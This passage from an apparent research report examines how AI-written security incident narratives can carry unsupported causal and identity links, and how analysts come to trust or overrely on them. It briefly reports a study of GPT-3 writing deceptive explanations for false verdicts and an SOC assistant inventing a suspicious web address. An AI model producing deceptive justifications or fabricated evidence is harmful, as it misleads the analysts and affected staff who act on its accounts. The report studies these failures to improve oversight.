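The method greatly helped the two Llama models, which often failed at the direct task and sometimes wrote computer code instead of a summary. It made little difference to the Qwen models and lowered the score of GPT-5, the strongest model in the test. Summaries with no minority opinions still scored above 6 for expressing disagreement. In the researchers' example, the summaries contrast good performances with a weak plot, and the grader may have given credit for that, even though it doesn't show that critics disagree about the plot.

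Separating the two jobs is useful for incident narratives. Software could list what each record implies about each claim before a model starts writing, so that an analyst can see the conflicts. The merging step is unsuitable because it would give each record one vote. A single record can outweigh several others, and records that share a source would get several votes for the same evidence.

### What the hotel booking changes

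The booking is a good example of a record that should count for more than others. A remote attacker could have signed in from almost anywhere, and would seldom happen to use the network of the hotel where the employee had a room. The email, the PowerShell process and the transfer are much weaker evidence of who signed in, because all three also occur on ordinary days.

The booking also raises the question of where her laptop was, which the original narrative didn't address. The company's firewall logged the transfer from it, so it was either in the office or connected to the company's network from outside. If she had it with her and was connected remotely, the records are consistent. If she had left it in the office, someone or something else started PowerShell at 10:05. That could have been a scheduled backup or an intruder. If it was an intruder, the laptop is a more urgent problem than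 the account.

An account that keeps the gap and the conflict could read:

> At 09:02 the email gateway delivered a suspicious email to the employee. No record shows whether she opened it. At 09:40 someone signed in to her account from a hotel's network. She had a booking at that hotel, so the sign-in may have been hers. PowerShell ran on her laptop at 10:05, and at 10:12 the laptop sent 40 MB to an outside host. The records do not show who or what started either event, or what data was sent. The file server's logs had stopped arriving, so nobody can yet tell whether anyone accessed it. The analyst should call the employee before locking the account, to ask whether she signed in and where her laptop is.

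This version is about twice as long as the original and less satisfying as a story. It puts the booking next to the sign-in, where a reader deciding whether to lock the account will see it. If the employee says she signed in and has the laptop with her, the analyst still has to explain the 40 MB. If she says she didn't sign in, the analyst should lock the account at once and look for the missing server logs.

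## Unsupported links between true facts

The cautious account of the constructed incident gives the same times as the original narrative but omits most of the links between events. Reviewers can easily overlook such a link because a single word can create it, and the events it connects can both be true.

### Order, cause and identity

A time link is a claim that one event came before another. A causal link is a claim that one event brought about another, which would not have happened as it did otherwise. An identity link is a claim that two records involve the same actor, whether a person, account, machine or program. A cause can't come after its effect, so the wrong order disproves a causal link, but the right order doesn't prove one.

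The original narrative said that at 09:40 the attacker "signed in to her account from an unfamiliar address, and at 10:05 ran PowerShell on her laptop". The verb "ran" has no subject of its own, so the grammar alone implies that one person did both. No record identifies that person, and the only connection between the two events is that the account and the laptop belong to the same employee.

"Then" and "after which" suggest a cause less obviously. Strictly, they mean only that one event followed another, but people seldom put two unrelated events in one sentence, so most readers will also infer that the first caused the second.

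| Wording | What readers take from it | What the records show | What would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerShell ran, *then* the laptop sent 40 MB. | An order | Times from two clocks, seven minutes apart | An event that both tools logged, to compare the clocks |
| PowerShell ran, *after which* the laptop sent 40 MB. | An order and a cause | The same two times, on one laptop | A log entry naming the program that opened the connection |
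| *The attacker* signed in and ran PowerShell. | One hostile person did both | An account and a laptop with the same owner | A session number in both records, and evidence that the owner wasn't responsible |

### Clocks and shared accounts

Even a claim that one event came before another can be wrong when the two records come from different tools. Suppose the firewall's clock is right and the laptop's clock runs eight minutes slow. Sorting the records by timestamp puts the PowerShell process, stamped 10:05, before the transfer the firewall logged at 10:12. But the process really started at 10:13, so it can't have caused the transfer.

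Analysts can rely on the order of two events only if the time between them is longer than the largest likely difference between the clocks. An eight-minute error could reverse the order of the PowerShell activity and the transfer, which are seven minutes apart, but not the order of the email and the sign-in, which are 38 minutes apart. Time zones cause larger errors when one tool logs local time and another logs universal time. Some firewalls also log a connection when it closes, so a long transfer may have started well before its timestamp.

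An analyst can measure the difference between two clocks if both tools logged the same event. The endpoint monitor logs the connections that the laptop opens, so it should have its own entry for the transfer. If that entry is timestamped 10:04 and the firewall's 10:12, the laptop's clock is eight minutes behind the firewall's.

Shared accounts cause similar problems for identity links. Several administrators may use one account, and an intruder with a stolen password may use an account while its owner is also signed in. Records under one name can therefore include more than one person's actions. Network addresses are also unreliable identifiers, because many devices can share one address, and an office network may give the same address to a different laptop later the same day.

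One person can also appear under several account names. *GARNET*, by Gong, Liu and colleagues, describes a staged attack in which the intruder began as "www-data", an account that web servers commonly run under. The intruder then used a standard command to switch to an employee's account, "phopkins", and read the file that holds the system's hashed passwords. An analyst who grouped the records by account name would see two people. In this case, the link between the two accounts is well supported because the log recorded the switch.

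### True events in a false order

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) tested whether automatic checkers notice when a text describes each event correctly but in the wrong order. In its example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and Amy later goes out with John. If a summary mentions the outing first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence, though each statement is still true.

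The MontageLie test set has 1,303 cases, about half from television transcripts and half from literary texts. Each case starts with a long source text and a correct summary. GPT-4o mini split the summary into events in the order they happened, and a program shuffled them. GPT-4o mini then wrote a new summary from the shuffled list, adding one event at a time, with instructions to treat each event as happening after everything already written.

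Each source has four false summaries at different levels of difficulty, measured by the share of event pairs in the wrong order. The share is 80% to 90% at the easiest level and 5% to 15% at the hardest. The phishing narrative has four timed events, or six pairs. Swapping PowerShell and the transfer would reverse one of the six pairs (17%), so a realistic mistake in an incident narrative would be close to the hardest level.

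Shuffling the events barely affected how well the summaries read. Two annotators reviewed 200 of the false summaries and judged 94% to 98% coherent, depending on the level.

Zheng and colleagues scored each checker by how reliably it rated correct summaries above false ones. A perfect checker would score 100, and guessing would score about 50.

| Checker | What it examines | Score |
|---|---|---|
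| FActScore, using GPT-4o mini | Each atomic fact | 50.45 |
| ROUGE-1 | Shared words | 53.96 |
| AlignScore | Each sentence | 56.63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | The whole summary | 58.71 |
| Qwen 3 32B | The whole summary | 63.49 |
| GPT-4o mini | The whole summary | 64.23 |

FActScore splits a text into atomic facts and checks each one separately. A correct summary and its shuffled version contain nearly the same facts, so FActScore gives them nearly the same score and tells them apart no better than chance. The same model scored almost 14 points higher when it read each summary whole, so the splitting must account for most of FActScore's failure.

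The researchers tested GPT-4o mini, five sizes of Qwen 3 and four Llama 3 models, none of which was among the strongest even in 2025. Larger Qwen models mostly did better at reading whole summaries, with scores rising from 50.90 for the smallest to 63.49 for the largest, so current models would probably do better. But a stronger model wouldn't fix FActScore, because a model that judged every fact correctly would give both versions full marks.

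### What checking the order adds

Zheng and colleagues propose a checker called DoveScore that also looks at the order of events. It has three steps:

1. A model splits the text into events, such as "Dr. Lin submitted her resignation", and descriptions that don't depend on time, such as "Octopuses have three hearts".
2. The model checks each of these against the source.
3. The model lists the correct events twice, in the order the source gives and in the order the text gives. The order score is 1 minus the share of pairs that differ.

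The final score is

*e* × (share of events that are correct × order score) + (1 − *e*) × share of descriptions that are correct

where *e* is the share of all the facts that are events. Suppose a narrative reports only the four timed events of the constructed incident, all correctly, but swaps PowerShell and the transfer. The order score is 5/6, so DoveScore gives it 0.83, while a check of separate facts would give it 1.

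With GPT-4o mini, DoveScore scored 65.25 on MontageLie, 14.8 points above FActScore and 8.6 above AlignScore, but only one point above GPT-4o mini reading the whole summary. At the hardest level, it scored slightly lower than that baseline, 57.87 against 58.57. Its main advantage is reporting wrong facts and wrong order separately, which makes errors easier to find.

The order of events should be easier to check in incident narratives than in novels. Security records carry timestamps, so if the clocks agree, a program can sort the records without using a model to infer their order.

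The right order still doesn't establish a cause. Consider this version of the incident:

> A suspicious email arrived at 09:02. Someone then signed in to the employee's account from an unfamiliar address at 09:40, after which PowerShell ran on her laptop and 40 MB went to an outside host.

Every event is correct and in order, so an accurate DoveScore would be 1. A reader would still believe the phishing story, even though the employee may have signed in from her hotel while backup software ran on her laptop. DoveScore also covers only the events that a text mentions, so leaving out the hotel booking doesn't lower the score. It weights all pairs of events equally, so swapping two routine events lowers the score as much as swapping a cause with its effect.

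### Unsupported causes in outage diagnosis

When an online service fails, engineers want to know which fault caused the rest. Large services consist of many small programs that call each other, so a fault in one often shows up as errors in another. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) used 300 faults with known causes from two test systems to test how language models reason about such failures.

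Each model received the alerts set off by a fault, along with a map of the system's components or tools for exploring it. It had to give three ranked explanations, each naming a component, a type of fault, and the path along which the failure spread. The study tested six open models with 3 to 104 billion parameters: Llama 3.2, two sizes of Qwen 3, Llama 3.3, Command R+ and a version of DeepSeek-R1. Its 48,000 simulated scenarios cover only 300 faults, reused with different models, methods and inputs.

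GPT-5 then reviewed the reasoning in 3,073 of the runs for 16 kinds of failure, such as inventing evidence, misreading a measurement or contradicting an earlier statement. Three of the 16 are errors about links, and the table gives the share of runs with each. ReAct is the step-by-step search method used in ALERT-BENCH. In the single-pass method the model sees everything at once, and in Plan-and-Execute it writes a plan before it searches.

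| Failure | Single pass | ReAct | Plan-and-Execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims a cause that neither the alerts nor the map supports | 83.9% | 72.5% | 60.2% |
| Claims a cause that contradicts the order of events | 26.3% | 22.6% | 15.8% |
| Blames the component that noticed the problem instead of its source | 13.5% | 15.4% | 14.2% |

These figures count a run if any of its three explanations has the failure, so they don't show that most of the causal claims were unsupported. The models had to give three explanations even when they had good evidence for only one. Crashes may partly explain the lower rates for Plan-and-Execute, since the two smallest models hit errors in 77% and 87% of their runs with that method.

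The clearest signs of a wrong diagnosis were settling on one explanation too early, repeating steps without progress, choosing evidence arbitrarily and failing to drop a claim that later evidence contradicted. Each was associated with a drop of at least 15 percentage points in the share of correct diagnoses. Unsupported causes and ordering errors were not among the clearest signs.

Unsupported links can do harm even when the diagnosis is correct. The researchers counted a run as correct if any of its explanations was right, so a run could pass on its first explanation even if its third contained a bad link. A model can also name the right fault and be wrong about how the failure spread. On one of the two systems, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model using ReAct identified the right component and fault type in 29% of runs, but gave a path that exists on the map in only 2%. Nearly all of its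 correct diagnoses therefore came with an impossible account of how the failure spread. An engineer could still fix the fault, but a SOC that used such an account to decide which machines to isolate would choose the wrong ones.

A path on the map isn't necessarily the one the failure took. Riddell and colleagues counted a path as valid if its components were connected, whether or not the failure had spread that way. Llama 3.3, using Plan-and-Execute on the same system, gave at least one valid path in 78% of runs but found the right fault in only 29%.

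Giving the models more records of real connections didn't necessarily help. Leaving out alerts from traces, which log the calls between services, usually made the paths and the full diagnoses more accurate. The researchers noticed that the models concentrated on the calls and overlooked other connections, such as which machine a service ran on. The trace alerts were also numerous and noisy, and could hide more important alerts.

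### Fixing the links before the model writes

A natural remedy is to have ordinary software establish the links first, so that the language model only has to describe them. *GARNET*, the system by Gong and colleagues, does part of this. A program reads the logs and draws a graph of users, accounts, terminals and other entities. It connects two entities only if at least one log entry links them, and stores the times of all such entries with the connection.

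The graph doesn't show which connections belong to an attack, and its connections have no direction, so it can't show which event caused which. A language model picks out the attack in two passes. In the first, it follows the graph one connection at a time and decides whether adding each one completes the attack scenario. In the second, it removes every connection the scenario doesn't need. It explains its decisions along the way, and these explanations become the narrative.

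Completeness helped make jurors confident in a story, but it is a poor test of whether a connection belongs to the attack. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the first pass tends to include less certain but "plausible" connections. The second pass removes real attack alerts along with harmless ones. In one scenario, the share of harmless alerts that the system kept fell from 1.4% to zero after the second pass, but the share of real attack alerts that it kept also fell, from 81% to 55%. The shorter account is easier to read but less useful to an analyst who needs to find everything the intruder touched.

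Across six staged attacks, GARNET removed an average of 80% of the original detector's false alerts. The researchers measured how well it separated real alerts from false ones. They illustrated its written explanations with a case study but didn't test whether the explanations were faithful to the logs.

In *Enhancing Network and Endpoint Detection and Response Systems*, a University of Turku thesis, Saha (2026) uses fixed rules, rather than the model, to link alerts from network and endpoint monitors. The rules join two alerts into one incident only if they fall in the same time window and fit the same attack pattern, which depends on the network port involved. For example, the rules pair an alert on the port for Windows file sharing with suspicious PowerShell activity. The model then receives a summary of the joined incident, with instructions to use nothing else and to separate evidence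 from assumption.

Saha checked 12 of the resulting reports, six by GPT-4o and six by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found no hallucinations, such as invented addresses, invented host names or unsupported claims about severity. But he compared the reports only with the joined summaries. Public datasets that cover the same attack from both the network and the endpoint are rare, so he took the network alerts from one dataset and the endpoint alerts from an unrelated one. All six incidents therefore join events that had nothing to do with each other. In one, the rules matched a port scan with a remote desktop program and treated the program as the cause of the scan, though the two came from different networks.

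Saha acknowledges that he built the incidents to test the system, and he warns that matching by time alone can lead to the "coincidental fusion" of unrelated attacks. His results still show that a report can be faithful to its input when its main link is false. The rules kept the model from making up links, but the model had no way to detect a false link that the rules had made. The thesis also reports that the rules condensed 575 alerts into six incidents, but the number of alerts came from a formula, so this reduction doesn't show how much work the system would save a real SOC.

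### How often a rule joins the wrong records

Saha expects that real networks can avoid false joins by matching on shared identifiers, such as addresses and user sessions. This would help a great deal, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a company's 600 machines together produce six false endpoint alerts an hour, at random times. If a rule joins each network alert to any endpoint alert in the next ten minutes, the chance that it finds at least one unrelated alert is

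1 − e^(−*n*)

where *n* is the average number of unrelated alerts in the window and e is about 2.718.

| What the rule requires | Unrelated alerts expected (*n*) | Chance of a false join |
|---|---|---|
| An alert within ten minutes | 1 | 63% |
| The same, from an address that 100 machines share | 0.17 | 15% |
| The same, from the same machine | 0.0017 | 0.17% |

Requiring alerts to come from the same machine makes joining unrelated ones several hundred times less likely, but much of that benefit disappears if a hundred machines share the address used to identify them. False alerts also aren't random in practice. For example, a nightly backup can set off two security tools. Joining those two alerts is correct, since they have the same cause, and the only error would be labeling the result an attack.

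Rules can also miss links. A ten-minute window would separate the phishing email from a sign-in 38 minutes later, and some intruders wait weeks before using a stolen password. Saha's rules also discard any alert that only one of the two tools raised, so an attack that only the firewall detected would never reach the model.

In the constructed incident, a rule that links events on the same machine within ten minutes of each other would link the PowerShell process to the transfer. That link justifies investigating them together, but it doesn't show that PowerShell sent the data. One advantage of the rule over a model's "after which" is that an analyst can read it and count how often it was wrong in past cases. A narrative can keep that advantage by reporting only the rule's finding that the laptop sent 40 MB about seven minutes after PowerShell started on it. To find out whether PowerShell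 sent the data, the analyst needs the endpoint monitor's entry for the connection, which may name the program that opened it.

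## How analysts use AI-written accounts

An unsupported link in a narrative does no harm until someone believes it or acts on it. A narrative persuades an analyst if it changes what they believe about the incident. An analyst relies on a narrative if they follow it, for example by locking an account, closing a ticket or copying the text into a report. Overreliance is following an AI output when it is wrong.

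Being persuaded by a narrative is different from relying on it. An analyst might find the phishing story convincing but still call the employee before locking her account. Another, with forty alerts left in the queue, might lock it without considering whether the story is true. Relying on a correct narrative is not a mistake, since narratives are written for analysts to use.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that check software for vulnerabilities, uses older research on people and automation to distinguish two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the tool didn't flag. An analyst who followed the narrative and locked out an employee who had signed in from her own hotel would make an error of commission. An analyst who read in the narrative that the file server was untouched,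 and so never looked for its missing logs, would make an error of omission.

### What an experiment has to measure

Counting how often analysts follow a tool doesn't show whether they overrely on it. Suppose teams A and B each receive 100 narratives, 90 of them correct. Team A follows the 90 correct ones, while team B follows 80 of the correct ones and all 10 wrong ones. Both teams have a reliance rate of 90%, but only team B overrelies on the tool. To measure overreliance, an experiment has to include wrong narratives and count the responses to them separately.

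To measure excess confidence, researchers need each analyst's stated probability and the probability the records warrant. They also need a comparison group that sees the same records without the narrative, because analysts may be overconfident even without it. Suppose the records warrant 45%, analysts who see only the records say 50%, and analysts who also read the narrative say 85%. Those who read the narrative have 40 percentage points of excess confidence, and the narrative accounts for 35 of them. Some of the narratives should also be correct, so that researchers can distinguish careful analysts from those who distrust every narrative.

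### Google's analysts compare summaries

In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) tested AI-written summaries on 18 security analysts at Google, 12 of whom had at least ten years' experience. They selected 50 closed incidents from 2022 and 2023, ten each of phishing, malware, exposed credentials, cloud intrusions and coin mining (in which an attacker uses someone else's computers to generate cryptocurrency). An analyst had already summarized each incident at the time, and the researchers had Gemini 1.5 Flash write a second summary.

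The model worked from the incident's ticket, which contained the alert details and the analysts' investigation notes. It didn't have to search logs or work out what had happened, so its task was easier than writing the narrative of the constructed incident. The prompt was to write two or three sentences in plain language, stick to facts and make no assumptions.

In the first experiment, 15 of the analysts read tickets, compared the two summaries of each incident, and explained which was better. They preferred the human summary in 128 of 211 comparisons (61%) and the AI summary in the other 83. The human summaries did best on malware incidents, where analysts chose them 79% of the time. On phishing and coin mining incidents, analysts chose the two about equally often.

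The table shows how often the analysts mentioned each quality as a fault or a strength of the AI summary.

| Quality | AI summary worse | AI summary better |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 89 (42%) | 9 (4%) |
| Completeness | 73 (35%) | 87 (41%) |
| Concision | 35 (17%) | 23 (11%) |
| Readability | 5 (2%) | 29 (14%) |

The AI summaries' main weakness was accuracy. They left out important details in 35% of comparisons, but analysts praised them slightly more often for including details the human summaries lacked, such as how the attacker got in.

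Some of the errors closely resemble those in the phishing narrative. One analyst complained that a summary of a leaked key "states a guess at the vector for the key leak", which is the same mistake as writing that the email stole the employee's password. Another summary implied that security software had blocked malware before it could run, but the first stage had run and the software had stopped only the second. A third reported that a project's owner was working to improve security. The ticket didn't mention this, but a reader without the ticket would have no reason to question the reassurance.

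The figures count complaints rather than errors. Analysts reviewed each of the only 50 AI summaries about four times on average, so one bad sentence could produce several complaints. Errors that nobody noticed don't appear in the figures, and the researchers who sorted the complaints couldn't look for them because they couldn't see the tickets. Comparing the complaints of analysts who had read the same summary would be an easy way to estimate how many errors each analyst missed.

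These analysts were well placed to find errors because they had the tickets open, the researchers had asked them to judge the summaries, and they spent a median of 3 minutes and 23 seconds on each incident. The experiment therefore shows that experienced analysts can find errors when they look for them with the evidence at hand, but not how often they would do so in routine work, when a summary arrives at the end of a shift and nobody has asked them to check it. Lawyers, auditors and affected staff also read these summaries, and may never see the ticket.

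### When analysts edit the draft

In the second experiment, 15 analysts wrote summaries themselves, starting from scratch or from Gemini's draft. They reported correcting at least a few factual errors in 44 of the 75 drafts (59%) and none in 27 (36%), and gave no answer for the other four. The median edit changed 27% of the draft. The analysts left about a quarter of the drafts almost unchanged, which could mean that those drafts were good or that the analysts missed their faults.

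Analysts found editing easier than starting from scratch for 48% of the drafts and harder for 17%. They took an average of 250 seconds with a draft and 310 without one, but the difference could be due to chance because there were so few summaries. They probably spent much of the time reading the ticket, which an analyst who had handled the incident wouldn't need to do.

Two analysts who hadn't taken part in the earlier experiments then compared the 75 edited summaries with the originals written by humans. In 150 comparisons, they preferred the edited summary 116 times (77%) and the original 17 times (11%), and rated the two about equal the other 17 times.

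This result favours AI drafts, but it doesn't show how much the drafts contributed. Analysts had written the originals during real incidents, possibly in a hurry. The edited versions were about 30% longer and came from experienced people who had just read the whole ticket and had no other tasks. Analysts in the second experiment had written 67 summaries from scratch under the same conditions. Comparing the edited summaries with those would have isolated the effect of the draft, but the final comparison used only the originals.

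The two judges could also have preferred a fuller summary that contained an error, so their preference doesn't establish accuracy. Even so, the result is reasonable evidence that a careful editor can turn an unreliable draft into a summary at least as good as the one a SOC would otherwise have had.

The analysts who edited the drafts were less enthusiastic than the judges. Of 13 who answered a survey, seven preferred to work from a draft and five preferred to write alone. Several disliked having to check every fact. One valued writing summaries because it made them step back and check that they had answered the case's original questions and that everything made sense from start to finish. An analyst who edits a finished story may skip that check, since reading a story exposes fewer gaps than building one.

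### Do persuasive explanations change decisions?

Kramer and colleagues studied analysts using AI-written incident accounts, but didn't know in advance which statements were false. Several other experiments have used questions with known answers, but they tested members of the public on tasks unrelated to security.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, recruited 320 people online. Each person used short tables of facts to make 20 judgements about either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases, depending on the task and the prompt. A quarter saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

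The explanations made no meaningful difference to accuracy, but they did affect reliance. People followed the prediction more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The increase for somewhat persuasive explanations fell just short of statistical significance, and reliance tapered off when the explanations were extremely persuasive. The researchers had expected reliance to keep rising with persuasiveness and accuracy to fall. They also found no good evidence that explanations changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

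The result for neutral explanations matters most for incident narratives. The phishing narrative contains no exaggeration or emotional language, so a SOC would not remove the risk by telling its model to write in a flat tone.

Marusich and colleagues then ran unplanned exploratory analyses, whose results need confirming. People followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, but much of the extra reliance in the explanation groups came from wrong predictions, which could explain why accuracy didn't change. Suppose the AI is right in 70 of 100 cases, and an explanation makes people follow an additional 3% of its correct predictions and an additional 7% of its wrong ones. They gain 2.1 correct answers from the 70 cases and lose 2.1 from the other 30, so their accuracy stays the same while their overreliance grows.

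Two other exploratory results are consistent with this finding but weaker. People took longest to respond when the explanation was extremely persuasive, although their times varied widely. About 23% of people who saw persuasive explanations were more accurate than the AI, compared with 31% of the others, but this difference could be due to chance.

The participants also learned after every answer whether they had been right, which should have helped them work out when to distrust the AI. Analysts seldom get such quick feedback and may never find out that they wrongly closed an alert.

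### Longer explanations raise confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) came closer to measuring excess confidence. The researchers showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o to exam and trivia questions, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The questions were hard, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right.

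One experiment varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version, of about nine words, gave only the answer and the model's confidence level. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident when the explanations were long.

Long explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this as the probability that people gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference too small to count as a real decline.

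People who read explanations in the models' usual style scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the probabilities the models assigned to their own answers scored 0.75 to 0.78. Those probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but little of it reached readers through the text. On the exam questions, people also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, which is roughly what this report means by excess confidence.

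However, most participants had little chance of checking the answers. When they overruled the model on an exam question, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. An analyst who searches the logs is in a much better position to check an account.

Length may also be a problem for honest accounts. The cautious version of the constructed incident is about twice as long as the original, and some readers could trust it more for that reason alone. But most of the added sentences are about what nobody knows, and people in the same experiment became less confident when the model expressed doubt.

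### Explanations for false claims

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of what happens when an AI argues for something false. In the study, 1,192 people rated news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and could change their answer. Some saw only the verdict, and others also saw an explanation that GPT-3 had written for it.

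A wrong verdict with no explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in the false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in the true ones by another 0.72. The verdict therefore accounted for most of the effect, but the explanation increased it by more than 40%.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and the limits of the rating scale may explain part of the difference. Someone who rates a true headline at 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation but down three after a deceptive one.

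People did notice some bad reasoning, and believed false headlines 0.35 points less when an explanation didn't logically support its verdict. This ability would give analysts little protection against the phishing narrative, because an odd email is a logical reason to suspect a stolen password.

Participants who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not detectably harder to mislead. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline were slightly more likely to believe it if it was false and came with an explanation. The researchers measured only how much people thought they knew, so this doesn't show that experts are easier to fool.

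The researchers used old text from a model they had prompted to defend false verdicts, and they kept only the better explanations. A model that writes incident narratives has no such instructions. But an analyst who reads a wrong narrative, like the participants in the experiment, sees a false conclusion with a plausible reason for it. The main difference is that the analyst can check the records.

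### What practitioners fear

Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners, who rated overreliance as the most serious of five risks, ahead of hallucinations. The interviewers supplied the list, so the ranking doesn't show how many practitioners would have raised overreliance unprompted. Most blamed overreliance on human weaknesses, such as inexperience, fatigue, time pressure and feeling less accountable for a decision shared with an AI. They also mentioned that models can give coherent explanations for wrong answers, as one would expect from the story model. A few admitted that they don't always verify a model's output.

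One SOC manager predicted how analysts could gradually stop reviewing a model's output. They find that the model works well in everyday life, then for security tasks, and one day they skip a review because it is easier. They do it again, and eventually the model is making decisions without anyone having agreed to let it. An engineer thought better models would solve the problem, reasoning that overreliance does no harm if the output is never wrong.

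Both could be partly right. Suppose a better model cuts the narratives with a serious error from 20 in 100 to 2, and analysts who used to catch 90% of the errors now catch only half. Uncaught errors fall from 2 to 1. The SOC would lose this whole benefit only if the analysts stopped catching errors altogether. But analysts who rarely see errors may also lose the skill of finding them, which several practitioners worried about.

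Some practitioners argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's mistakes, while others considered models most useful for junior staff. If both are right, junior staff will use these accounts the most but won't be able to reliably correct them.

### What analysts do with drafts

Ndichu and colleagues describe a study in which 45 analysts in one SOC sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. The analysts mostly used it to understand things rather than to make high-stakes decisions. The most common topic was explaining commands, at 31% of queries, followed by writing and editing text at 22%. These figures don't measure whether the model's answers improved the analysts' investigations.

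Two researchers worked as analysts in a university SOC for 14 months and built an AI assistant for their colleagues. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues, 2026) examines 108 real tickets on which six of the SOC's more experienced analysts chose to use the assistant. It searched the logs, looked up addresses and drafted a report with a verdict and a recommendation. The analyst then wrote the report that closed the ticket.

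The analysts reused text from the draft on 98 tickets (91%), including 35 where they used it verbatim. They sent the assistant a follow-up message on only 17. High reuse isn't evidence of overreliance, because analysts have no reason to rewrite a correct draft. They were also willing to disagree with the assistant, changing its verdict on 36 tickets and removing its recommended action on 34, often while keeping most of the text.

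Their disagreements went almost entirely in one direction, however.

| Assistant's verdict | Tickets | Analyst agreed | Analyst chose a less serious verdict | Analyst chose a more serious verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 38 | 38 | – | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 26 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 8 | – |

The analysts agreed every time the assistant called an alert harmless. They may well have been right, since most alerts are harmless. But the practitioners in Thurner and colleagues' study feared missed attacks most, and these records contain no example of an analyst catching an attack that the assistant had dismissed.

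On 26 tickets, analysts deleted the assistant's expressions of uncertainty and changed "uncertain" to "harmless" before filing the report. In 15 of these cases, the change was probably reasonable because the alert concerned a type of network tunnel that students commonly set up on their own devices. The analysts knew this, but the assistant didn't have that information. However, someone who reads the final report can't tell whether the analyst used local knowledge to resolve the uncertainty or just deleted it.

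The assistant also invented a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The address looked plausible because it fitted the pattern in the alert, and the analyst learned it was invented only by asking for its source. Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant. They looked for fabrications when they reviewed the tickets and recorded only this one, which is encouraging. But nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so the study can't show how many wrong verdicts the analysts accepted.

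The assistant seemed to save time. The three analysts who used it most estimated savings of roughly 30% to 50%, although the researchers had no measured times for tickets done by hand. Towards the end, one of these analysts said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." This could mean that the tool was useful or that the analyst was becoming dependent on it.

*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes six months that the researchers spent in a company's security operations center, where they built several tools with its analysts. One tool turns the records of an incident into a structured account of what happened, how and why, with a list of missing data and assumptions. The researchers report that analysts treated the tools' output as provisional and checked it before using it in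 their work.

A new recruit said they started investigations with this tool to understand the root cause of an alert, and that it could help train other newcomers. It probably can, because a recruit who doesn't know where to begin needs a starting point. But a recruit who reads an explanation first may look for records that fit it, as Sunde and Dror's forensic examiners seem to have done with their background stories. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people overrely on AI less when they have to make their own decision before seeing the AI's. The recruit could spend five minutes on the alert and write down a first guess before opening the account.

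### Do AI accounts help or mislead?

The evidence that AI accounts help comes mostly from trained analysts doing realistic work. They praised the AI summaries for including details that people had left out, two of them usually preferred edited drafts to the originals, and the analysts in the university SOC believed they saved a good deal of time. For many alerts, the realistic alternative to an imperfect AI account is no investigation. These findings do not show that the final decisions were more accurate.

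The evidence that AI accounts mislead comes mostly from studies of members of the public, who often couldn't check what they read. Explanations made them rely more on an AI but didn't make them more accurate. Longer accounts raised their confidence without improving their judgement, and false claims were more believable when they came with reasons. These effects probably extend to analysts in some form, since expertise gave only limited protection in the studies of jurors, detectives and forensic examiners, but it is unknown how large they are in a SOC.

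Both sets of results are compatible with the finding, cited in *Trusting the Tool*, that explanations reduce overreliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. An analyst can check "The laptop sent 40 MB" with one search. To check "The file server was untouched", the analyst would have to discover that the server's logs had stopped arriving, which is nearly as much work as investigating the server from scratch. Analysts are therefore likely to correct wrong numbers and names but miss gaps and unsupported links.

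No published experiment appears to have given trained analysts misleading incident narratives and measured both their decisions and their confidence. Each of the main studies lacks at least one of these elements.

| Study | Trained analysts | Accounts of real incidents | Errors known in advance | Confidence or belief measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kramer and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
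| Banstola and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Marusich and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Steyvers and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Danry and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Thurner and colleagues propose part of the missing experiment as future work. Senior and junior analysts would sort alerts under time pressure, with and without a language model, while the researchers varied the reasoning, sources and confidence the model showed. Without waiting for that study, a SOC could take twenty closed cases with known causes, plant one unsupported link or hidden gap in the narratives of half of them, and mix all twenty into an ordinary week's training. If its analysts catch most of the wrong numbers but few of the planted gaps, it will know which claims need a separate check.

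## Checking each claim against its source

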